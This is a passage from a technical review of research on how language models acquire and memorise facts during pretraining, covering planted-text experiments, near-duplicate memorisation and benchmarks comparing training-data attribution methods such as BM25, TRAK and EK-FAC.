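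Questions about events after a model's training data ends can measure how well it guesses. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three OLMo 2 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on such questions, after removing any that at least one of the models could answer without seeing the answer options. The models still scored between 33% and 44%, above the 25% expected from random choice. They scored between 54% and 68% on questions about entities whose names appeared exactly once in the training data, and between 87% and 92% on frequent entities. Because the models guess better than chance, the scores for entities seen once are less impressive than a 25% baseline suggests. Those scores may also reflect more than one mention, since Ye and colleagues counted exact strings and acknowledge that this can miss paraphrased or indirect knowledge.

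Guessing works much less well without a list. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) sorted questions by whether their answers appear in FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus of 97 million educational web documents. For each question, they retrieved 100 documents with BM25, kept those that contained the exact answer, and had a language model judge whether the surrounding text answered the question. The last step removed coincidental matches, such as a page about a team's loss to South Carolina for a question about who had won a basketball championship. They found supporting documents for 66.2% of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and for 70.9% of 10,570 questions from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia.

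A model with 1.9 billion parameters, pretrained only on this corpus, correctly answered 19.6% of the supported Natural Questions and 11.4% of the supported SQuAD questions, compared with 0.8% and 1.5% of the unsupported ones. Missing documents may not explain the whole gap, because some unsupported questions, such as "Who won last year's NCAA women's basketball?", are hard for other reasons. When Gu and colleagues gave the model the passage that accompanies each SQuAD question, it still did better on supported questions (67.2%) than on unsupported ones (55.4%). They concluded that knowledge from training helps a model use a passage, but the unsupported questions may simply be harder.

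Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 verified documents as on those with 1 to 5, except in models with 561 million parameters, where it was no higher. Gu and colleagues suggest that models of this size lack the capacity to memorise. That is doubtful, because smaller models in the Wikipedia experiments learned common facts well. The 561-million-parameter models answered fewer than 3% of supported questions even when given a training passage containing the answer, so they may have been unable to do the task.

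### Learning and forgetting during training

A count for the whole corpus does not show when the model learned a fact or whether it later forgot the fact. Gottesman and colleagues tested their largest model every 20,000 training steps. For each interval, they counted how often a fact's two entities appeared together and noted whether the model's answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Both kinds of change were more common for frequent facts. Across the intervals, the model forgot 5.2% of facts with more than 1,000 co-occurrences, yet it learned 8% of those with only 1 to 10. The test records only whether an answer is right or wrong, so some of these changes may be small shifts between two answers that the model scored almost equally.

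The timing also varied with the kind of fact. The model learned most facts about countries between steps 80,000 and 100,000, and most facts about religions between steps 60,000 and 80,000. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in existing models given further training. These models repeatedly learned and forgot facts about frequent entities, and barely learned facts about rare ones.

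The wording of a mention may also matter. Among facts with more than 10 co-occurrences, Gottesman and colleagues found that those answered correctly had a larger share of passages that named both entities explicitly, instead of using a pronoun or a description such as "the 47th president". The difference was small for moderately common facts and clearer above 1,000 co-occurrences. This is a correlation, and they suggest testing for a causal effect by replacing pronouns with names in the training text.

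Mentions of an entity under other names also seem to help. Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B about entities by their main names and found that the main name's own frequency had almost no correlation with accuracy once they accounted for the entity's total frequency.

### From a count to particular documents

Counts give a rough idea of how much support a fact has. Kandpal and colleagues found that TriviaQA questions often have between 100 and 100,000 matched documents in the Pile. If a third of these contain the answer, as in their hand check, a question with 1,000 matches has around 330 documents that state the answer, plus any that the software missed. Most supported questions in Gu and colleagues' study had 20 verified documents or fewer, but the researchers examined only 100 candidates per question, so they could not have found more than 100.

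Quiz questions also tend to be about well-known things. In Gottesman and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia, about three-quarters of the entities with any hyperlinks had ten or fewer. Facts about such entities may appear on only a few pages, so we can't assume that everything a model could learn is repeated as often as the link between Warsaw and Poland.

Counts cannot show which documents taught the model a fact. They give every matched page the same weight and ignore every other page, so a news item about ministers returning to Warsaw is left out because it never mentions Poland. Common facts probably also appear in more varied wording and have more pages about related facts. Comparing corpora does little to separate the effects of frequency, wording and related pages, because the same facts tend to be common in every corpus. Across the five corpora that Kandpal and colleagues examined, the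 rank correlations between document counts for TriviaQA questions ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Researchers can separate these effects by removing chosen co-occurrences and retraining the model. A developer planning to make a model unlearn a fact can use a count to estimate how many documents the forget set might need, but not to decide which ones.

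## Planted text: how scattered passages add up to one memory

Researchers can avoid many of the problems of counting by writing the text themselves. They invent a passage or a fact, insert it into the training data a chosen number of times and in chosen wordings, then test what the model retains. Because the material is invented, the model cannot have learned it from anywhere else. If the researchers choose at random which items to insert and how often, they can measure the effect of repetition without comparing famous facts with obscure ones.

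Some experiments plant a single passage ten times, and others plant hundreds of short documents about one fact. For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers had a language model write 200 to 300 documents about each invented entity in each language. The documents averaged about 20 tokens and stated or implied the facts in forms such as blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. The test questions never appeared in the training data.

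### Ten versions of one passage

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested whether slightly different versions of a passage reinforce each other. They generated 100 passages of 100 tokens and hid ten versions of each in its own public-domain book. They left one version unchanged and replaced a fixed number of tokens at random positions in each of the other nine. They then fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the 100 books, going through them once.

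The test for whether the model had memorised the original passages compared them with 100 similar passages it had not been trained on. Each passage's score was the model's loss on it divided by a second model's loss on it, which corrects for passages that any model could predict easily. A low score suggests that the passage was in the training data.

They summarised the scores with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen passage from the training data scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With 100 passages of each kind there are 10,000 possible pairs, and an AUC of 0.90 means that 9,000 of them are in the right order.

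Ten exact copies gave an AUC of 0.90, and a single copy gave 0.59. The AUC was 0.87 when the nine altered versions each had 4 tokens replaced, 0.84 with 8 replaced, and 0.68 with 32. Together, the altered versions made the original much easier to detect, even though none of them contained the whole passage. Shilov and colleagues call this mosaic memory.

These figures don't show how much one altered version is worth, because the AUC levels off as copies accumulate. In a later study, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, also trained models on different numbers of exact copies. They then looked up how many exact copies gave the same AUC as the original plus nine altered versions. If that number is ν, each altered version is worth

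ρ = (ν − 1) / 9

exact copies. In one run with 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, ν was 6.36, so ρ was about 0.60. Across four small models from different developers, the average value of ρ ranged from 0.60 to 0.65 with 10 tokens replaced, and from 0.13 to 0.19 with 50 replaced.

The researchers also cut each passage into 20-token pieces and scattered them through the training data. A full set of pieces contributed 0.48 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, although the model was unlikely to see two pieces together. Keeping the pieces in order with ten random tokens between them raised this to 0.70. A developer who deletes every exact copy of a passage therefore leaves variants and fragments that still contribute to memorisation. This may help explain why models can complete some passages that developers have removed from the training data.

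The AUC can be high even when the model cannot recite the passage. Shilov and colleagues gave a 1.3-billion-parameter model the first half of each passage and compared its continuation with the original using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared sequences of words. The average was only 0.175 after ten exact copies, 0.108 when nine of the ten versions had 10 tokens replaced, and 0.062 after one copy. The altered versions also raised the BLEU score, but most of the memorisation reflected in the AUC was too weak for the model to reproduce the text.

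Paraphrases added less than versions with a few words changed. Shilov and colleagues had three language models reword the passages, and each paraphrase was worth between 0.13 and 0.34 of an exact copy. Paraphrases that kept more of the original four-token sequences were worth more. A version with 15 tokens replaced at random was worth 0.43, even though the replacements badly distort the meaning. The researchers concluded that this kind of memorisation depends mainly on shared tokens, but cautioned that larger models trained from scratch may behave differently. In the university news article *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, Ntumba (2026) writes that "reworded" text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies. The experiments support this for small edits but not for paraphrases.

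However, all of these tests measure memory for wording, not knowledge of the facts in a passage.

### Near-duplicates in real corpora

Shilov and colleagues looked for natural near-duplicates in both studies. In the first, they sampled 2,000 passages that each occur between 32 and 1,024 times in the Pile. Almost 30% had at least one near-duplicate that differed in at most 4 of its 100 tokens, and 10% had more of these near-duplicates than exact copies. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search covered only passages that themselves occur at least twice.

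For the second study, Shilov and colleagues used SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. They chose 100 passages that each occur about 1,000 times. On average, each passage had about 4,000 further versions that differed from it by at most 14 edits, and more than 20,000 that differed by at most 50. These figures are estimates scaled up from a scan of 5% of the corpus, and they do not describe typical text because the researchers deliberately chose heavily repeated passages.

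Some of these near-duplicates come from templates. Wikipedia has a series of almost identical articles on French communes, in which only the name and a few details change. Training on one such article can help a model memorise the wording of another, even though the two state different facts. Similarly, a near-duplicate of an almanac entry on Warsaw could be an entry on Lima. A search for similar wording will therefore find some documents that do not state the fact being traced.

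### Strong memories with weak self-influence

The Pile and SlimPajama counts imply that many memorised passages have substitutes in the training data. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured how such substitutes affect a record's influence. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. One record's influence on another is the average loss on the second in models trained without the first, minus the average loss on the second in models trained with the first. This is similar to a leave-one-out effect. A record's self-influence is its influence on its own loss.

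Of the 1,500 records, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 were made up of 100 records in five versions each. One version had the original answer, and each of the other four had a single token changed.

Records with near-duplicates appeared to matter less to their own memorisation (average self-influence 0.50) than unique records did (1.41). Yet when a model trained on all 1,500 records answered the questions, its answers were much closer to the training text for records with near-duplicates (average BLEU score 0.363) than for unique records (0.070).

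The near-duplicates accounted for the missing influence. A unique record's largest influence was on average 9.1 times its second largest, compared with 1.3 times for a record with near-duplicates. As in the coverage result, one member of a group could stand in for another, but here only partially. One likely reason is that each model was trained on a random half of the data, so a model trained without a given record still saw two of its four near-duplicates on average, and about one model in 16 saw none. Removing one record from the full dataset, where all four near-duplicates remain, would probably have an even smaller effect.

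An example from Meeus and colleagues also shows that a model can reproduce much of a record's wording but get its facts wrong. According to the record, a fish wholesaler named Lee Lantz invented the name "Chilean Seabass" in 1977. The model had trained on this record and its near-duplicates, and it repeated most of the answer, including the other names Lantz had considered. But it gave the inventor as John L. L. Smith and the date as the 1960s. The answer's BLEU score was 0.499, compared with 0.086 for an example the model had seen in only one version and 0.062 for one it had not seen.

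### Small gains that add up and fade

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tested facts as well as wording. (This is a different team from the Chang and colleagues who ranked web passages by influence.) They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and continued pretraining on its original data while inserting passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They inserted some passages only once and others ten times, once every 100 training steps, either as identical copies or as paraphrases.

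At each step, the researchers measured the log probability that the model gave to the correct ending of three kinds of sentence: one copied from the passage, a paraphrase of it, and one that combined information from several sentences. In the 7-billion-parameter model, all three log probabilities rose soon after each insertion, then fell until the next. Inserting identical copies of the passage produced larger gains than inserting paraphrases, but those gains faded faster. By the end of the 2,000-step measurement, the remaining gains were similar.

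Gains this small can add up to knowledge. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each document permanently adds 0.05 to the natural logarithm of the probability of the right answer. One document then raises a probability of 0.1% to about 0.105%, a change no ordinary test would detect. After 124 such documents, the probability is about 50%.

The gains in the experiment faded, with the model losing a roughly constant fraction of its improvement each time the number of steps since the last insertion doubled. Chang, Park and colleagues infer that if a fact appears too rarely, each gain disappears before the next one arrives, and the model never learns the fact however long training continues. They suggest that this explains why models perform poorly on rare facts. They estimated the interval beyond which this happens by extending fitted lines, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. If it is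 right, how much a document helps the model learn a fact depends partly on how soon another document about that fact follows.

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data that included planted text. The main models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Each has a counterpart trained without the planted text. The researchers randomly assigned items, including book passages, biographies and test questions, to appear between 0 and 256 times. They also removed documents already in the corpus that matched these items. The planted text made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

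The same number of copies generally left a weaker memory in the larger corpus, where they were further apart. When the planted text appeared only in the first quarter of training, models with 1 billion parameters no longer retained it at the end. When it appeared only in the last quarter, they retained it better than when it appeared throughout. The same documents can therefore be enough to teach a model something in one training run but not in another, and which documents are necessary also depends on the rest of the corpus and the order of training.

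Each planted biography uses templated sentences to give nine details about an invented person, such as nationality, birth date and university. When prompted with the rest of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus chose the missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy if the corpus contained 16 copies of that biography. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name. Accuracy also differed between kinds of detail, such as occupations and email addresses, so a model can learn one fact from a document without learning another. Real people seldom appear in identical templated biographies, so the number of copies needed may be different for natural text.

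### Copies, paraphrases and retellings

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether models learn facts better from paraphrases than from copies. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found in 2024 that paraphrasing raised a model's recall of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%, according to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Chang, Park and colleagues found no such advantage.

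Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes in each training step. In their tests with a batch size of 64, a 7-billion-parameter model improved over its first 20 or so exposures to identical copies, then became sharply worse as it overfitted to them. Rotating the original with nine paraphrases kept the model improving for about 40 exposures. With a batch size of 256, the larger amount of ordinary text in each step limited overfitting in a similar way, and copies did about as well as paraphrases or slightly better. Allen-Zhu and Li used a batch size of 96, and Chang, Park and colleagues used 2,048. This explanation fits both results, but the studies also used sequences of different lengths, and Lee and colleagues tested the effect of batch size on only six documents.

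Retellings had a larger effect than paraphrases. Lee and colleagues collected 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports too recent to be in their models' training data. They had a language model rewrite each one as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. These retellings put the same knowledge into a new context, whereas a paraphrase changes only the language. They then continued training existing models on different mixtures, keeping the total amount of text about each document the same.

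The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model after 100 further training steps, under conditions close to those of its original pretraining. The first two columns of results are scores on multiple-choice questions. The third is the average log probability of a phrase from the original document, and values closer to zero are better.

| Text added in training | Stated facts | Inferences | Exact phrase |
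|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.30 |
| Original | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.00 |
| Original and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.33 |
| Original, paraphrases and retellings | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.56 |
| Retellings only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −11.99 |

The model trained only on retellings, without the original documents, did best on both sets of questions. It was also the worst at predicting the original phrases among the models given extra text, so a test of wording would have been a poor guide to how well it had learned the facts. Deleting a document may therefore do little to remove a fact if other people have explained the document's contents elsewhere.

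The improvements are modest, since even the best model answered fewer than half of the questions about stated facts. They also depend on model size. A 1-billion-parameter model gained little from retellings, while the advantage grew from 7 billion parameters to 32 billion. Related language models wrote the retellings and the test questions, so a shared style could have raised the scores. However, the retellings contained the answer phrases less often than the originals did. Lee and colleagues also found a benefit from retellings written by people, but could test this on only two documents.

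For Hubble, Wei and colleagues trained additional models on paraphrases of the planted biographies. When the biographies were repeated many times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better than the one trained on exact copies at giving a person's details from the name alone. But training on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not enable models to answer the original questions. Varied wording seems to help models use what they learn in new contexts, but not reliably.

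Documents on related subjects can help too. Lee and colleagues added either works that the original documents cited or textbooks on the background knowledge they assumed. Both improved learning when added to the paraphrases, but they were not consistently better than an equal amount of paraphrased text. The cited works helped more with stated facts, perhaps because they contained the answers about twice as often as the textbooks did. The textbooks helped more with inferences, although they contained those answers no more often than the cited works did. The textbook result is some of the clearest evidence from planted text that a document can help a model learn something the document does not state.

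### Facts that no sentence states

Models can also answer questions whose answers are never stated in the planted text. The inference questions in the table require the model to draw a conclusion from one or more statements in a document. Training on the originals barely improved the scores, even though they contained all the necessary information. Adding retellings raised the scores by about seven percentage points.

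Chang, Park and colleagues saw a similar difficulty with sentences that combined several parts of a passage. Each insertion improved the model's predictions for these sentences less than its predictions for copied or paraphrased ones, but the gains usually faded more slowly. In both experiments, the pieces of an inference came from a single source document, which makes the task easier than combining hints from unrelated pages.

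Wei and colleagues planted conversations between speakers with random usernames, whose remarks reflect assigned personas. When given a username and asked to choose the right persona from ten, a model did little better than guessing. When asked instead which of ten usernames belonged to a persona, the 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly up to 34% of the time for conversations repeated 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing. A developer who used only the first test would conclude that the model had inferred nothing about these people. Removing the inference would also require finding the conversations that hint at it, and a search for documents stating the username and persona together could miss them.

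## Attribution tests where the right documents are known

Researchers can also use planted text to test attribution methods, which score training documents by how much they contribute to a model's output. They mix the documents that state a fact with thousands of others, ask the model about the fact, and check whether a method ranks those documents near the top. They nearly always count only the documents that state the fact as correct, so a method gets no credit for finding others that influenced the answer.

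### The first benchmark

Akyürek and colleagues named this task fact tracing in 2022 and built two datasets for it. The first, FTRACE-TREX, uses sentences from encyclopaedia abstracts, labelled with the facts they state. The researchers hid one name in each sentence to make about 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples, then fine-tuned an existing model, mT5, on them. For each of the 31,479 test questions, an average of 83 examples stated the fact being tested. The researchers called these examples proponents.

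The tests covered only facts that mT5 appeared to learn during fine-tuning. The right answer was not among the model's top three before fine-tuning and ranked first afterwards. Scoring every training example would have taken too much compute, so each method ranked a shortlist for each question. The shortlist contained all the examples that state the fact, BM25's top 100 results, 100 examples with the same answer and 100 chosen at random. Using a shortlist makes the task easier for every method except BM25, because the wrong examples that BM25 ranks highest are still included.

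BM25 still came first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.78. TracIn, which multiplies the gradients of the question and the document at several points in training and adds up the results, reached 0.62 at best. A method that compared the model's activations reached 0.64. It worked best with activations from the first layer, which suggests it was mostly matching words, as BM25 does.

The second dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, contains invented facts about numbered entities. Each entity has four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so a question and the examples that state the fact often use different names for the same entity. For every question, TracIn's top-ranked example stated the fact, while BM25's mean reciprocal rank was 0.88. Across all questions, 99.5% of TracIn's top ten examples stated the fact, compared with 52% of BM25's.

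In 2023 the developers of TRAK, a gradient method that compresses each gradient into a shorter list of numbers, tested it on FTRACE-TREX with a smaller mT5 model. TRAK was better than TracIn at finding the documents that state a fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.42 against 0.09, but much worse than BM25, which scored 0.77. However, removing the examples TRAK ranked highest had a larger effect on the model. The developers picked 50 facts, removed examples from the training data and fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy on those facts fell by 34 percentage points without TRAK's top-ranked examples, by 10 without BM25's, and by only 12 without any of the examples labelled as stating the facts.

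### Why the ranking of methods changes between benchmarks

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, argued that FTRACE-TREX favours BM25 because its questions share so many words with the examples that state the facts. To avoid this overlap, they selected training examples whose answers were among 20 chosen entities and replaced the answer in half of each entity's examples. For instance, they changed "Italy" to "Canada" in an example about where the cheese caciocavallo was created. A model trained on such examples gave Canada as the place where Pietro Ferrero died. The examples responsible for this error are those that taught the model to replace Italy with Canada, and they need not mention Ferrero.

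The ranking of BM25 and gradient similarity reversed between the two tests. On the altered facts, with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, BM25 had a recall of 0.31 in its top 50 documents and gradient similarity had 0.63. On a small version of FTRACE-TREX, BM25 had a recall of 0.87 and gradient similarity had 0.26. Comparing the model's internal activations also gave 0.63 on the altered facts, so gradients were not essential to the better result. A plain product of gradients, which does not correct for their length, scored only 0.23.

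Jiao and colleagues also removed the ten top-ranked examples for each entity and retrained the models. The 8-billion-parameter model then gave the altered answer 1% of the time when they had chosen the examples by gradient similarity, and 27% of the time when they had used BM25. On FTRACE-TREX, removing the examples ranked highest by LESS, a gradient method, lowered accuracy more than removing those ranked highest by BM25. This was true for all three models tested, although LESS was far worse at finding examples that state the fact. Some answers would probably have changed after any retraining, so the differences between methods are more informative than the size of each drop.

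A shared rare name is enough for a word search to succeed. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tried to weaken this shortcut in *DataDignity*. They trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles, along with rewritten versions of each article and decoys. A decoy kept the article's subject, name and much of its wording, but lacked or changed the facts needed to answer the test questions. They also disguised many questions, for instance by surrounding them with irrelevant text. On average, the best of eleven search methods put a correct document in its top ten for 37% of answers. A ranking model they trained to tell correct documents from decoys reached 52%.

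This ranking model learned which documents support an answer, which is different from learning which ones influenced the language model. The language models also trained on the decoys, which repeat the invented name in a familiar context. A decoy may therefore have helped a model learn about the subject, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

Tests without an answer key avoid this problem. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) generated sentences with a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts. They then trained the model for one more step on the documents each method ranked highest for a sentence, and measured how much the sentence's probability changed. BM25's top document changed it by 159% on average, compared with 134% for their own gradient method and 2% for a random document. With 20 documents,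 their method was slightly ahead, at 77% to BM25's 68%. This suggests that documents that share words with an output can affect it. However, the test measures the effect of training on documents again, which for a repeated fact can be very different from the effect of never training on them.

### A benchmark that changes one thing at a time

The benchmarks use different models, questions and training text, so comparing them cannot show why a method succeeds on one and fails on another. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to separate these factors. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts and varied one property of the training data at a time.

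In the first task, each fact is about a made-up function that always returns the same value, such as a function f7 that returns v7. The researchers added both symbols to the model's vocabulary, so the model had no earlier training on them. Another language model wrote documents of about 250 tokens stating that f7 returns v7, in seven styles that included tutorials, cheat sheets and test files. The test question, "The output of f7(67) is", requires the model to apply the fact in a new setting, because none of the documents about f7 contains the phrase "the output of" or uses an input between 1 and 100.

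The facts in the second task are rules for sending objects to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch. A document about suitcases lists eight examples and then states the rule, for instance that suitcases with a red strap go to Birch and all others to Cedar. The question is about a "valise" with a certain combination of properties, and neither the word nor the combination appears in the documents.

Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50 and the number of facts from 25 to 100. For the functions, they also made versions of the training data with one distractor for every document. A distractor is a single line such as "The output of g7(41) is v7". It uses the question's wording and contains the right answer, but is about a different function.

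Each method's score was its recall in the top N, where N is the number of documents that state the fact. With 50 facts and no distractors, a random ranking would score 0.02.

With 50 function facts, TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with 50 documents per fact. Recall for EK-FAC, an influence function that approximates the Hessian one layer at a time, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Recall for the plain product of gradients never exceeded 0.12. Adding distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero and EK-FAC's to 0.18 or less. On the sorting rules, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. The number of facts usually made less difference, although with ten documents per fact, EK-FAC's recall dropped from 0.67 for 50 function facts to 0.22 for 100.

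Redundancy is probably not the only reason TRAK's score fell. The standard version compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers, and the score of a version that kept 126,976 fell only from 0.97 to 0.51. Yu and colleagues also kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so adding documents reduced how often the model saw each one, from 200 times with one document per fact to four times with 50.

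BM25 had a recall of 1.00 on both tasks, and between 0.89 and 1.00 with distractors. Every document about f7 contains the symbol "f7", which is rare in the training data, so BM25 gives it a high weight. A distractor shares more of the question's ordinary words but has "g7" where the question has "f7". In the sorting task, each rule has its own property words, such as "red strap", which appear in both the question and the documents. Inventing the facts ensures that the model did not already know them, but it does not remove BM25's advantage.

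### Confident predictions leave small gradients

BM25's success shows that the text contains enough information to identify the right documents. Yu and colleagues traced the gradient methods' failure to two causes, the first being the loss function.

The usual training loss, −ln p, is also called cross-entropy. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −ln[p/(1 − p)], which compares the correct token's probability, p, with that of all other tokens combined. The derivatives of the two losses with respect to p are

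−1/p for cross-entropy, and −1/[p(1 − p)] for the negative log-odds.

The first is (1 − p) times the second. By the chain rule, the same is true of the gradients with respect to the model's parameters:

∇(−ln p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−ln[p/(1 − p)]).

The cross-entropy and negative log-odds gradients point in the same direction, but only the cross-entropy gradient necessarily shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident. The negative log-odds gradient always has a length between 1 and √2 when measured with respect to the scores that the model converts into probabilities.

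Suppose a model has learned that Warsaw is the capital of Poland and gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.99 in an article that states the fact. The factor (1 − p) is then 0.01. If the same article contains a date to which the model gives a probability of 0.1, the factor for the date is 0.9, or 90 times as large. The date and other unpredictable details will therefore account for most of the article's gradient, and the token that states the fact will contribute very little. The question's gradient contains a similar factor, but it multiplies every document's score equally and so does not change the ranking.

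This effect is called gradient saturation. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues described a version of it in which gradients from fine-tuning provide little information about a fact's source if the model already knew the fact when fine-tuning began. In the new benchmark, the model learned the facts during fine-tuning, but it was confident about them by the end, when most of the methods measure gradients.

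A small gradient is correct for a fact the model already predicts well, because one more training step on that fact would change the model very little. The same text may have changed the model much more earlier in training, when p was low. Repetition makes the problem worse, because each document that states a fact helps the model predict the others.

Saturation also helps to explain why distractors harmed TRAK's rankings so much. TRAK multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens. This factor was between 0.007 and 0.009 for documents about the functions, because the model had memorised them, and between 0.17 and 0.20 for distractors, which contain random numbers. TRAK therefore gave distractors about 20 to 30 times as much weight and ranked a distractor first for every question.

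### Averaging over a document hides the tokens that matter

A document's loss is the average loss of its tokens, so its influence score is also an average of token scores. In most documents, only a few tokens relate to the fact. Averaging weakens the signal from those tokens, an effect Yu and colleagues call dilution.

Suppose an article has 240 tokens. Three are relevant to the question and score 1 each, while the other scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. The article's expected average is 3/240, or 0.0125. An unrelated article of the same length has an expected average of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2/√240, or about 0.013. Roughly one unrelated article in six will score above 0.0125, so in a collection of thousands, hundreds may outrank the article that states the fact.

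If only the ten highest token scores in each article count, the article that states the fact averages about 0.6 and an unrelated one about 0.42. Chance typically moves these averages by only about 0.03, so the two are easy to tell apart.

Averaging also favours short documents. A distractor has about 12 tokens, so one relevant token adds about 20 times as much to its average as it would to a 240-token document's. When Yu and colleagues summed the token scores instead of averaging them, using the negative log-odds, the recall of the plain gradient product with distractors rose from 0.05 to 0.85. Much of the loss of recall that distractors seemed to cause therefore came from their short length.

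### Two repairs and what they recover

Two changes could address these two causes. The first calculates the documents' gradients with the negative log-odds, which removes the factor (1 − p). The second averages only the highest token scores in each document. The table gives recall with 50 facts, averaged over different numbers of documents per fact, when only the ten highest scores count.

| Method and task | Neither repair | Top ten tokens | Negative log-odds | Both |
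|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product, functions | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient product, functions with distractors | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Gradient product, sorting rules | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| EK-FAC, functions | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC, functions with distractors | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC, sorting rules | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Yu and colleagues could apply both repairs to six methods, which started from cross-entropy and allowed tokens to be scored separately. The repairs together raised each method's average recall across all tasks by 35 to 72 percentage points. The plain gradient product gained the most, and TrackStar, which was designed to search whole pretraining corpora, gained the least. Standard TRAK does not produce token scores, so only the first repair applies to it. That repair left its recall for functions at 0.07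 with 50 documents per fact.

In one example from the sorting task, changing the loss from cross-entropy to the negative log-odds moved a document that states the rule from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th. The highest-scoring tokens tended to be the names of objects with cross-entropy, but the possible answers, "Cedar" and "Birch", with the negative log-odds.

This raises a doubt about the near-perfect scores on functions. Each function has its own answer symbol, so without distractors, any method that looked for documents containing "v7" would also score 1.00. Distractors contain "v7" too, but only once, while a document about f7 usually repeats it in examples, tables or code, so counting the symbol might be enough even with distractors. This shortcut is not available for the sorting rules, where all the facts share two answers, and the repaired methods did much worse there. With both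 repairs, EK-FAC's recall was 0.87 for five documents per rule, 0.20 for 30 and 0.41 for 50.

Akyürek and colleagues had checked for this shortcut on FTRACE-TREX by giving every example with the right answer the same score. This baseline's mean reciprocal rank was only 0.15, so the better methods in that test were doing more than matching answers.

The repairs also change what the scores estimate, because influence functions are derived from the cross-entropy loss the model trained on, while the repaired scores use the negative log-odds and only ten selected tokens. The repaired scores may still be a better guide to where a model learned something, but only experiments can establish this. The best number of tokens to keep was larger for the sorting rules than for the functions, and someone investigating a real model can't choose the number by checking scores against documents already known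 to be right.

The results on functions show that a method can find the documents that state a fact even when many documents state it. Each of 50 such documents may have a tiny effect, but the method only has to score them above unrelated documents to rank them correctly.

### Removing the chosen documents from FTRACE-TREX

Yu and colleagues then ran a stricter version of the removal test that TRAK's developers had run on FTRACE-TREX. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter version of mT5 and chose 50 facts that the model answered correctly only after fine-tuning. The training data contained 11,522 examples labelled as stating these facts. For each method, they removed the same number of examples, about 0.7% of the total, as selected by that method, and fine-tuned the original mT5 again on the rest. They repeated this with up to eight random seeds.

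They also retrained models on the full data. These control models answered only 86% of the 50 facts correctly on average, because one training run can miss facts that another learns. TRAK's developers had measured their drops from 100%, so differences between training runs alone could account for the 10-point drop they reported for BM25 and the 12-point drop for the labelled examples.

The table gives the drops in accuracy relative to the control models, in percentage points. The last column covers 5,797 other facts that involve the same relations, such as other people's birthplaces if one of the 50 facts is a birthplace.

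| Examples removed | Average share of a fact's stating examples removed | Drop on the 50 facts | Drop on other facts with the same relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled stating examples | 100% | 9 | 1 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| TRAK, original | 13% | 8 | 4 |
| TRAK, negative log-odds | 24% | 40 | 12 |
| EK-FAC, original | 17% | 30 | 11 |
| EK-FAC, both repairs | 28% | 46 | 14 |
| Gradient product, both repairs | 18% | 23 | 8 |

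Removing every example labelled as stating a fact lowered the retrained models' accuracy by 9 points, to about 77%. Removing the examples chosen by EK-FAC with both repairs lowered it by 46 points, although on average these included only 28% of the examples that state a given fact. The results for the labelled examples and BM25 come from three training runs each and have standard errors of 3 and 5 points, so the difference between them is uncertain. The gap between these two and the best gradient method is too large for the standard errors to explain.

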